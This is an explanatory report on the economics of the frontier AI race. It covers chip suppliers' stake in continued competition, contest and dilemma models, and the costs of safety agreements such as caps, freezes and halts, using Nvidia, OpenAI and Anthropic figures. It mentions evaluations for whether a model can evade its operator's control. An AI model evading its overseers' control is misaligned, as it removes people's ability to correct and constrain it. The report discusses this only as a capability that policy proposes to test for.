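# Who profits from continued AI competition, and how that affects safety agreements

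## What is a stake in continued competition?

The companies competing to build the most capable general AI models, usually called frontier laboratories, are mainly in the United States and China. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In China, Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026). Suppliers sell the laboratories chips, memory, cloud computing, data centres and power. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) says that the American and Chinese governments both see AI as critical to a contest for supremacy. Researchers, officials and some of the laboratories have proposed agreements to make this competition safer, and most of those agreements would cost somebody money.

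Nvidia and OpenAI have different stakes in the same race. Nvidia designs AI chips and sells them to nearly everyone in the race, so it earns money whichever laboratory has the best model. In November 2025 it named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI as customers or partners (NVIDIA, 2025). Google and Microsoft buy from Nvidia even though both design their own AI chips. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres, at a gross margin of about 75 percent, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

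OpenAI has to outspend its competitors or fall behind them. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). Some of the money OpenAI loses goes to Nvidia as revenue.

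Nvidia also uses its own credit to support its customers, which makes the contrast less clear. It has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a site in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space for Nvidia hardware, Observer reports. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial partners announced a $500 billion pool to help customers, including frontier laboratories, buy its chips on credit, according to Network World's *Nvidia*. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose a buyer and have to pay on the guarantees.

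### Continuation, winning and freeze

A stake in continued competition is income, budget or influence that an actor has while a competition is undecided and would lose if someone won it or an agreement limited it. Nvidia's chip sales are the clearest example. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast that the company does not pick winners and needs to support everyone, as Exame's *'Não escolhemos vencedores'* reports.

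A victory by one laboratory would affect a chip supplier differently from a limit on everyone's use of computing, though. The winner would still need chips, but it could bargain harder over the price and might make its own. The Daily Upside's *In AI Chip Race, Nvidia's Biggest Customers Become Competitors* counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies working on technology that could reduce reliance on Nvidia. It is therefore uncertain how much Nvidia would lose if one laboratory won. A limit on everyone would cut its sales much more directly, and Nvidia's interest in avoiding one is the part of its stake that matters for safety agreements.

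A stake in winning is a gain that depends on one particular competitor, usually oneself, coming out ahead. OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), and it is unlikely to reach that figure if customers leave for a better model. An actor with this kind of stake has no interest in prolonging the race and would welcome its end tomorrow if it came out ahead.

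Someone has a stake in a freeze if they would gain from stopping the competition at its present ranking, as those in the lead typically would. *Tech-Aktien stürzen ab* (2026) reports that after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for a slower pace, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to stop open-source models and concentrate power in Anthropic. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) records a similar worry among critics of government intervention, who warn that intervention could mainly protect established firms and the profits they could not earn under open competition. A stake in a freeze is a reason to support an agreement, so not everyone who makes money from AI has a financial reason to resist safety rules.

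Google probably holds all three stakes. It supplies Anthropic with its own AI processors under a deal for several gigawatts of computing, according to The Daily Upside, so it earns more when Anthropic expands. It also trains competing models, so it may lose customers when Anthropic's models improve. And it could gain from rules that kept newcomers out, because it is one of a few established developers. Observer reports that sales of Google's processors contributed to Google Cloud's 103 percent revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026. The gain from such rules is harder to document because it would depend on how they were written.

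Nvidia's holdings are similarly mixed. Besides selling chips, it committed up to $30 billion to OpenAI and up to $10 billion to Anthropic, according to *Tech-Aktien stürzen ab*. That gives it a stake in both companies winning, but because they are rivals, each investment hedges the other.

### What an agreement would cost, and whom

Safety coordination means any arrangement in which competing companies or states jointly accept duties or limits to reduce AI risk. The forms below are ordered by how much those who profit from the competition would lose, from least to most. The order does not reflect how much risk each form would remove.

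| Form | What the parties accept | Whose income it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warning one another about accidents and dangerous model behaviour | Almost nobody's, though an embarrassing admission could cost a laboratory customers |
| Shared testing | Exchanging methods for finding dangerous capabilities | The leading laboratory's, if the methods give away how it builds its models |
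| Outside audit | Letting independent examiners inspect models and safeguards | Laboratories', through fees and late launches |
| Limits on training | Capping computing, or the pace at which capabilities grow | Suppliers', and that of laboratories trying to catch up |
| Halt | Training no more capable models at all | Everyone's in the rows above, plus investors who paid for future growth |

Sheehan's proposal for the United States and China stays near the top of this table. He wants the two governments to share ways of testing whether a model can, for instance, discover novel pathogens or evade its operator's control. But a method for testing a capability can come close to a recipe for building it. His rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it. He treats a binding agreement as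 a bonus, and thinks one with strong enforcement is probably out of reach for now.

An audit that delays a model's release by a month hurts the laboratory but has little effect on chip sellers, because the model has already been trained on their chips. It is unclear whether audits would constrain laboratories. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes doubts about the independence of some evaluators, who have close ties to the industry and draw on an overlapping pool of funders.

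The cost of a safety agreement rises sharply when it limits training. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it, would usually require such limits. OpenAI's financial plan of February 2026 included $665 billion for training and running models through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). Nearly $440 billion of that, about two thirds, was for training, the activity that the limits would restrict. CNA reports that a later plan put spending on computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion by the end of 2030.

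Suppliers would not lose that whole share, since laboratories could move some of the chips from training new models to running existing ones. A laboratory with OpenAI's losses might welcome a limit that also bound its rivals, since the same limit that reduced its suppliers' income could save the laboratory money.

Under a halt, the widest group of people has something to lose, including ordinary shareholders who have never thought about frontier training. Mills reports that Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on AI expansion over five years. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

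### The rival account: a race that nobody wants

All of this assumes that somebody benefits from the race. The better-known explanation is that nobody does, and that every competitor would prefer mutual restraint but keeps racing because it would fall behind if it held back alone.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, contains a version in which two rival states can both build drones that kill without human confirmation. If both accept a limit that each can verify, they keep rough parity and run less risk of accidental escalation. If only one limits itself, the other gains a decisive advantage in the air. If neither does, both spend heavily on a dangerous arms race. Whatever the other side does, each does better by continuing to build, so both continue and end up worse off than under the limit. Axios applies the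 same reasoning to the laboratories, arguing that AI may be safer if they all slow down, but that any laboratory that slows down alone risks defeat.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. Suppose ψ is 1 and both countries have a capability of 10, so each has a security of zero. If both slow down for safety's sake and reach only 6, their security is still zero and their systems are safer. If only one slows down, its security drops to −4, which gives each country a reason to keep racing.

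In a security dilemma, one state takes a step to protect itself, its rival cannot tell whether the step is defensive, and the rival's response leaves both less safe. For example, Chinese laboratories might test their models carefully but show nobody the results. American officials might then assume that no testing happens and tell their own laboratories to hurry, which would lead Chinese officials to cut the testing short. Sheehan fears something similar, writing that without information about the other side's safeguards, leaders in both countries will assume the worst.

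Whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma affects what could solve it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns 5 points to each country if neither races. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets between 0 and 3. Under these payoffs, a country does best to hold back if its rival does, because even the winner of a race runs serious risks. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Reassurance may be enough to escape it, whereas a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties or some other change in the payoffs. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, either dilemma can arise, depending largely on how bad states believe a loss of control would be.

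Neither account includes Nvidia, because the only players in the table of payoffs are the competitors, not a company that sells to both of them. Fear of rivals and a stake in continued competition would lead to different responses to an agreement that everyone could verify perfectly. If the competitors race only because they fear each other, they should all want to sign it, but a supplier with a stake in continued competition would still have a reason to object. Nobody can offer such an agreement today, so the evidence has to come from less direct comparisons.

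### Four tests

To see whether positions vary with financial exposure, we can compare actors who face the same foreign rival and read the same research but earn their money differently. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the laboratories were asking for a coordinated slowdown, while Huang suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyber risk doubled as a sales pitch. Fear of China alone doesn't easily explain why an American chipmaker and its American customers would disagree so sharply. But the disagreement doesn't prove that income shapes belief, because people who worry about AI may choose to work at one kind of company and people who don't at another.

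A better test is whether the same actor's position changes when its exposure changes. Nvidia's business with China could provide such a test. Customers headquartered there accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent of revenue, in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). If Nvidia opposed export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips abroad) less as that share shrank and more as it grew, self-interest would be the more likely explanation. Sincere belief would be more likely if Nvidia kept the same position even as it lost the market. However, the event that changes a company's exposure often changes the facts as well. A serious AI accident, for example, could lower a chipmaker's expected sales and also give it an honest reason to worry.

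A gap between what someone says in private and in public is strong evidence when it can be documented, but it seldom is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to current employees, told Mills that the companies continuously discuss internally whether they should stop. However, he is a critic of the industry describing other people's doubts, and an engineer's unease does not show that the chief executive believes something different from what he says in public.

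It also matters whether the actor gives something up for its stated view. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it would not go public that year because of concerns about AI safety, CNA reports. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that some experts suspect OpenAI was worried about how public markets would value a company with such losses, which would make waiting prudent rather than a sacrifice. Anthropic went public in November and raised more than $100 billion. By December OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion private round, and two investors thought it might have to list below the $1.25 trillion valuation it was asking for, Dina reports. The delay may turn out to have been expensive, but OpenAI's sincerity can be judged only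 by what it expected to give up when it decided to wait.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

A company's arguments could still be right even if it passes none of these tests and its position follows its income every quarter. In December 2025 Huang went to Washington to argue for selling competitive chips to China, and said that restrictions had not slowed Chinese progress in AI. Senator John Kennedy skipped the meeting. According to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025), Kennedy told reporters that he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on the question, and pointed to Huang's wealth and his wish for more.

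Kennedy had a point about advice, since it is reasonable to trust people less when they stand to gain from being believed and listeners lack the data or time to check what they say. But outsiders can study whether export controls have slowed Chinese laboratories by looking at chips and models, without trusting Huang at all. His interest is a reason to examine that evidence, but it doesn't show whether he is right.

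The same is true of the laboratories that want to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that care only about profit, and find that they can have good reason to hold back when the risk of a disaster that would end their profits is high enough. A selfish motive for restraint is therefore compatible with real danger, and in their model it depends on that danger.

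## How can a race that costs its competitors pay someone else?

Economists study such races with a contest model, in which rivals spend money to raise their chance of winning a prize and nobody gets the money back. The best-known version comes from the American economist Gordon Tullock, who was thinking about firms that spend money to win government favours. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) traces it to his papers of 1967 and 1974. In an AI race, much of what the competitors spend is their suppliers' revenue.

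### The contest, step by step

In Tullock's contest, a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. A laboratory that spends $30 million while the others together spend $70 million has a 30 percent chance.

Let V be the value of the prize, x what one laboratory spends, and Y what all its rivals spend together. Its chance of winning is x/(x + Y), so its expected profit is

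Vx/(x + Y) − x.

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)², and the laboratory gains V times that. It therefore keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

VY/(x + Y)² = 1.

Now suppose that there are n equal laboratories, all reasoning this way, so that each spends the same x. Then Y is (n − 1)x and x + Y is nx. Putting these into the equation gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and so

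x = V(n − 1)/n².

Together they spend n times as much, or V(n − 1)/n. Each has a one-in-n chance of winning, worth V/n, which leaves V/n² after subtracting its spending.

The table shows the result for a prize of 100 if all the spending goes to one supplier with a profit margin of 60 percent, somewhat below Nvidia's gross margin.

| Equal rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each nets | Supplier's profit |
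|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 40 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | 45 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 54 |

Going from two rivals to four cuts each one's net gain by three quarters and raises the supplier's profit by half, so the supplier would like more entrants and the laboratories already in the race would like fewer. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that newcomers reduce each competitor's expected gain in every Tullock contest, however sharply the odds of winning respond to spending.

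The share of the prize that goes to suppliers depends on the rules of the contest. In the basic version, even ten rivals keep a tenth of it between them. *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that a handful of rivals can spend nearly the whole prize if they move in turn. Two are enough if the odds of winning are very sensitive to spending. *From Monopoly to Competition* notes that the rivals keep nothing once doubling your spending relative to your opponent's at least quadruples your odds. For contests fought over many rounds, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that the rivals always keep something, but the upper limit on their spending rises towards the full prize as the minimum number of rounds increases.

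The supplier's income also depends on what the rivals think the prize is worth. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) points out that in the classic contest, rivals spend the same fraction of the prize whatever its size. If two laboratories come to believe that the prize is worth 200 instead of 100, their combined spending rises from 50 to 100, and the supplier earns twice as much even if they are wrong about the prize.

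### Capping the race

Suppose the two laboratories agree to spend no more than 10 each. Their chances are still even, so each expects 50 from the prize and nets 40, which is 15 more than before. The supplier's revenue falls from 50 to 20, and at a 60 percent margin it loses 18 in profit.

Under the cap, the laboratories gain 30 between them. The supplier loses 30 in revenue but no longer spends 12 on making the chips, so its profit falls by 18. The laboratories could therefore pay the supplier anything between 18 and 30 and leave nobody worse off. With a margin like Nvidia's 75 percent, the supplier would lose 22.5, and there would be less to bargain over.

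The cap also needs enforcing, because this is a prisoner's dilemma. If one laboratory keeps to 10, the other does best by spending about 21.6, which nets it 46.8 instead of 40. The laboratory that complies nets only 21.6, less than in the open race. The cheating also raises the supplier's revenue from 20 to 31.6. Compensating the supplier in advance would not remove its reason to sell chips secretly to a laboratory that was breaking the agreement. A payment that stopped when anyone cheated would discourage such sales better.

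### Freezing the race

A freeze ends the spending and divides the prize according to the current ranking. In a two-way race, a follower that could compete on equal terms expects to net 25, a quarter of the prize, by racing, so it will refuse any freeze that gives it less.

If the follower's frozen share is 20, it loses 5 compared with racing, while the leader gets 80 and gains 55. The leader could compensate the follower, cover the 30 in profit that the supplier loses when the spending stops, and still gain 20. But the follower would need to trust a dominant competitor to keep paying it, which would be difficult.

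A weaker follower should accept a freeze for a smaller share of the prize than an equal rival would. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a dollar spent by the leader improves its chances twice as much as a dollar spent by the follower. Each laboratory then spends 22.2, the leader wins two times in three, and the follower nets 11.1 on average. The follower would therefore accept a freeze that gave it more than a ninth of the prize. The supplier earns 44.4 from this race, compared with 50 from an even one, so it has a reason to help the weaker laboratory catch up.

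Having more competitors also makes a freeze easier to accept. In a race between four equals, each nets 6.25, so each would be better off with a freeze that gave it any share above a sixteenth. The competitors therefore have the most reason to want the spending stopped when there are enough of them for the supplier to earn the most.

### What the contest model leaves out

Laboratories also buy chips to run existing models for ordinary users. Suppose the supplier sells another 100 worth of chips for this use. The cap would then cut its profit from 90 to 72, a loss of a fifth, rather than from 30 to 12, a loss of three fifths. The loss would be smaller still if some of the chips freed from training went to serving users. Training also produces better models, which users value and a cap would delay. Assuming that all the losers' spending is wasted therefore makes a cap look better than it is.

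The model also leaves out accidents. Suppose the open race is 2 percentage points more likely than the capped one to cause a disaster that would destroy future business worth 1,000 to the supplier. The supplier's expected loss from racing is then 20, more than the 18 it would lose under the cap, so it should accept the cap without being paid. If the difference is only 1 percentage point, the expected loss is 10 and the supplier should refuse. A supplier that opposes a limit might be greedy, or it might just think the danger is smaller than the laboratories believe.

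A supplier that owns shares in the laboratories loses less from the cap. If it owned 20 percent of both, it would receive 6 of the 30 that they gain, and its net loss would fall from 18 to 12. It would need 60 percent of both to break even. Small holdings like Nvidia's in OpenAI and Anthropic should therefore soften a supplier's opposition to a cap on everyone, but they are unlikely to reverse it.

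### Who organises

A cap may be refused even when a side payment could leave everyone better off. One reason is that those who would gain from the cap may never organise. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake are better at organising than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Everyone in a large group benefits from its success whether or not they helped, so most leave the work to others.

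Suppose the amounts in the worked example are in billions of dollars, and the cap also spares 330 million Americans an expected harm of $33 billion, or $100 each. It would be foolish for any of them to spend a week lobbying Congress for $100, especially since one person's efforts would almost certainly change nothing. The supplier has $18 billion at stake and can hire people to lobby full time.

The main objection to Olson's argument is that large groups do sometimes organise, as the environmental movement has. Olson answered that large organisations often survive by giving members benefits that outsiders can't get, such as insurance or professional services. But many people also join causes because they think it's right.

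His argument also applies to AI, but it doesn't predict an easy win for the suppliers. The laboratories are a small group too, and in the worked example each gains 15 from the cap, nearly as much as the supplier loses, so they should be able to organise in favour of it. The suppliers have their own free-rider problem, because a memory maker or a power company can let the largest chipmaker pay for the lobbying. The public is the least organised group, and Olson's logic suggests that its interests will count most when they happen to match those of a rich company.

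### Leaders who keep the gains

A bargain can also fail because the person who decides on it would get a larger share of the gains from conflict than of the losses. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) measure this with a bias ratio, which divides the decision-maker's share of the country's winnings by his or her share of the country's wealth at risk. A general who would get 30 percent of the spoils of a war but owns 10 percent of what the country could lose has a ratio of 3.

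In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country can therefore expect to gain 20 (half of 40) and lose 30 (the 10 plus half of 40). A leader with a ratio of 1 faces the same balance as the country and stays at peace. A leader with a ratio of 3 counts the gain as 60, which exceeds the loss of 30, and attacks.

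If only one of the two leaders has a ratio of 3, the other country can buy peace with a payment of 10. If both leaders do, no payment will prevent the war. If neither leader is biased and they can make binding promises, they never fight, because peace saves the cost of the war and they can share the savings. Jackson and Morelli call this the unbiased peace.

Without binding promises, a payment can backfire by making the recipient stronger. In another of their examples, a payment of 8 keeps the peace but a payment of 10 leads to war, because the extra money sharply improves the recipient's chance of winning. A lab paid to slow down could likewise spend the money on chips.

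Compensation also rewards people for being difficult. Jackson and Morelli find that when payments are possible, citizens may prefer a leader more warlike than themselves, because such a leader can extract more from the other side. A supplier that expects compensation has a similar reason to exaggerate how much a cap would hurt it.

Bias helps explain why laboratories spend so much, but on its own it doesn't explain why one would refuse an equal cap. Suppose two chief executives each value the prize at twice what it is worth to their companies, perhaps because winning would make them famous. Each spends 50 in the open race, and their companies break even on average. Both would still prefer a cap of 10, because it leaves their chances of winning unchanged and saves each company 40. Bias could explain a refusal if the agreement made the prize smaller, or if most of the harm from racing fell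 on people outside the company.

The theory's main weakness is that it assumes both sides know their chances of winning. Overconfidence can also prevent a bargain. Suppose two equal laboratories compete for a prize worth 100, and each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning. After spending 25, each expects to net 55, so both would turn down a freeze that gave them 50 each, even if neither chief executive had any bias. Nobody knows the odds in the AI race, so overconfidence is a serious rival explanation.

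A model with two countries has no obvious place for a supplier, but the supplier's profits can affect a leader's incentives. Jackson and Morelli list benefits to companies with which a leader has ties as a possible source of bias. An official who owned shares in a chipmaker would have such a tie.

### Agreements that fail at home

Governments have to reach an agreement with each other and also win support for it from the people at home who can block it. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game. Each side's win-set is all the agreements that would get enough support at home, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. When an agreement's burdens or benefits are concentrated, he expects the people most affected to have special influence.

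Suppose two governments are negotiating the cap in the worked example. Without the supplier, either could get approval for any cap below 25. But the supplier has enough allies in one country's legislature to block any cap that costs it more than 6, which rules out every cap below 20. If the other government insists on a cap of 15 or lower, the two can't agree. A cap of 15 would cost the supplier 12, so a side payment of 6 would cut its loss to the 6 it will tolerate and make an agreement possible again.

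Paying someone other than the chipmaker may be cheaper. Putnam argues that a side payment should go where it most improves the chance of approval, regardless of how much it benefits the country as a whole. When Jimmy Carter needed the Senate to approve the Panama Canal Treaty, the White House offered wavering senators inducements such as public works projects. Compensating senators' constituents could likewise save an AI agreement, even if the chipmaker received nothing.

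Opposition at home can help a negotiator, who can say he would like to accept a proposal but could never get it approved. During the Panama Canal talks, American officials warned Panama that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. A government that refuses a limit on AI training and blames its chip industry may be telling the truth, or it may be using the industry as an excuse.

Disagreement within a country sometimes helps it reach an international agreement. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, and the United States promised to end its oil price controls. In each country, a powerful minority already wanted what foreign governments were asking for, and Putnam thinks the deal would have been impossible otherwise. AI labs that want a slowdown could be that minority in an AI negotiation, even while chipmakers resist.

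Critics usually complain that the theory is vague about who approves an agreement. Roesch, in *The Six-Party Talks*, calls its account of domestic approval underdeveloped and argues that the people a government answers to vary across time and place. For AI, the approval needed also depends on the kind of agreement. An American treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, but an incident hotline might need only the president, and a deal between laboratories might need only their boards and investors. We can't work out how much a supplier narrows the options until we know whose approval the agreement requires.

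### Spoilers, and wars that pay

Some people go beyond withholding approval and try to wreck an agreement. The political scientist Stephen Stedman called them spoilers in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), which defines them as leaders and parties who believe a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it.

He sorted spoilers by what they want. A limited spoiler has a fixed demand, such as a share of power or protection from prosecution, and will stop if it is met. A greedy spoiler asks for more when the risks look low and less when they look high. A total spoiler wants all the power and won't compromise. In the worked example, a supplier that would drop its opposition for 18 resembles a limited spoiler. If it then learned that the laboratories stood to gain 30 and raised its price to 29, it would be acting like a greedy one.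 Someone who rejected any limit on AI on principle, and so couldn't be paid to accept one, would be closer to a total spoiler.

The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) also distinguishes spoilers who have signed an agreement from those outside it. A laboratory that signed a cap and then secretly trained a model exceeding it would be the first kind. If the spoiler were a chipmaker that nobody had asked to sign, the agreement would need another way to constrain it, such as a rule on sales.

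Calling somebody a spoiler assumes that the agreement deserves to succeed. An article summarised in GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* argues that badly designed or imposed peace processes can encourage spoiling. This objection is stronger in a commercial race, where lobbying against a bill is legal and ordinary, and a company may be right that the bill is bad. Stedman was writing about people who kill to stop a peace. His label is therefore not useful for AI, although his distinctions between kinds of demand are.

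David Keen, who studies conflict at the London School of Economics, goes further and argues that the fighters themselves may not want to win. He writes in *Useful Enemies* (2012) that powerful actors are often "more interested in reaping the economic and political benefits of a conflict" than in ending it (quoted in Publishers Weekly's review). In Sierra Leone, government forces and rebels both paid for much of the war by trading diamonds, and some of them got rich. Keen applies the same idea to the United States, arguing that the need to justify a large military and its budget helped to sustain the war on terror, according to Times Higher Education's review.

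A profitable war can continue for other reasons. *Civil war termination* (2013) models a war in which both sides keep fighting because they cannot trust each other to share power. A side that disarms could end up controlling the whole government or being wiped out, so fighting on can be safer even when it is miserable and brings in no money. *Why do civil wars occur?* (2011) adds that many motives do not fit neatly into either opportunity or grievance. For example, a rebel who sells diamonds may need the money to defend his village.

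Keen's account fits the suppliers in an AI race better than the laboratories. Armies in Sierra Leone could earn money from the war itself, but a laboratory that loses billions a year on training is paying to compete in the hope of winning. Distrust explains the laboratories' behaviour better than Keen's account does.

### A dangerous race with no supplier in it

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model an AI race that becomes dangerous without anyone selling anything. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 would have a 30% chance of causing one.

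The teams also dislike losing to each other. Their enmity, e, ranges from 0, when they don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each picks a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). The risk of disaster is 1 minus the safety level.

When μ and e both equal 1, n teams run a risk of (n − 1)/n, which is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity, e, eliminates the risk for two teams but only lowers it to 60 percent for five. The risk at full enmity equals the fraction of the prize that n rivals spend in Tullock's contest. The two fractions match because of the numbers chosen, but in both models competitors try to get ahead in ways that leave them all worse off.

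Information makes this race more dangerous. If each of the two teams learns only its own capability, the risk rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up. The risk is also about 67 percent if both teams' capabilities are public, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. An agreement that revealed how advanced each laboratory was, without limiting what it did next, could therefore increase the risk.

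In the model, safety only slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objects that teams have a reason to be safe in at least some respects, because an AI has to be safe to be effective in the real world. That is true of faults that customers notice, such as a system that deletes their files, but it is less reassuring about a danger that appears only once a system is very powerful, after the race has been won.

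Paying off every supplier would leave this danger in place, because it comes from the teams' fear of losing to each other. But some remedies would cost a supplier money. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since having fewer teams usually lowers the risk. In their model, when enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows any team's capability, going from four teams to two cuts the risk of disaster from 75 percent to 50 percent. In the contest model, the same mergers cut spending from 75 to 50 and the supplier's profit by a third.

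## Which companies and investors earn from the AI race?

Anthropic had to publish a prospectus (Form S-1) before it went public in November 2026. The prospectus gives the most detailed account so far of how a frontier laboratory gets and spends its money.

### Who pays the laboratories

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47 percent from the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Payments from customers currently cover most of its spending. In the first half of the year they came to $16.3 billion, while its total computing bill was just under $9 billion. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held cash equal to 80 percent of that sum at the end of June. OpenAI, whose losses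 are far larger, depends much more on investors.

Some of Anthropic's customers are also its suppliers. Two companies account for about a fifth of its revenue, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Both rent computing power to Anthropic.

A halt to all AI sales would wipe out nearly all of Anthropic's revenue, because it has no other business. The effect of a limit on training is harder to predict. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This suggests that a laboratory unable to train new models would soon lose revenue. But customers switch to a new model because it's better, so if no laboratory could release a better one, many of them would probably keep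 paying for the model they had.

Anthropic would have more to fear from competitors catching up. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only about four months. If an agreement capped capability at the level of today's best models, the leaders would have to stop there, but everyone else could keep training until they caught up. Anthropic would then have to compete mainly on price. A freeze that held every laboratory at its current level would protect Anthropic's lead. Anthropic could therefore have a financial reason to support a freeze and oppose a cap.

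### Nvidia and the cloud companies

Much of the laboratories' spending reaches Nvidia through cloud companies, which buy chips and rent them out. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, accounted for $60.1 billion of that, and smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses for $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

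The hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia grew 23 percent in three months, which implies that they spent about $109 billion on them over half a year. Their total capital spending is higher because they also pay for buildings, power equipment and chips of their own design.

Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, almost four times Anthropic's revenue in its own third quarter. Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share repurchases, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Nvidia's shareholders are already receiving money from the race, whereas most of what Anthropic's shareholders hope for depends on future profits.

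Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing to China. A halt to all AI sales would eliminate almost everything Nvidia earns, while a limit on training would have a much smaller effect, the size of which depends on how customers use the chips.

### Memory, buildings and power

AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, which Nvidia buys from other companies. By the end of October, Nvidia had promised to spend $390 billion on supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that the increase came mainly from multi-year agreements to buy memory. Nvidia expects $69 billion of the total to fall due by late January 2027 and another $203 billion in the following financial year.

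Nvidia's agreements to buy memory give the memory makers some protection against a limit on training. If Nvidia's customers ordered fewer chips, Nvidia would still be committed to buying the memory. The memory makers would lose more later, when the agreements ran out and Nvidia signed smaller ones. A halt to all AI sales would be worse for them, because Nvidia would lose 93 percent of its revenue and be less likely to keep its commitments.

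Companies that own data centres or supply them with electricity depend heavily on the total amount of computing, but have less reason to care how much of it is training, since chips need a building and power whether they are training a model or answering questions. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's commitments last until 2045, and that the company has pledged to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres.

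Growth in demand matters most to those funding unfinished data centres. A limit on training would still leave plenty of demand for existing data centres, but a developer might struggle to find a tenant for a new one.

### Training and serving

Anthropic's prospectus provides the best available split between training models and serving users. The figures below are from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which estimated the last two rows.

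| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

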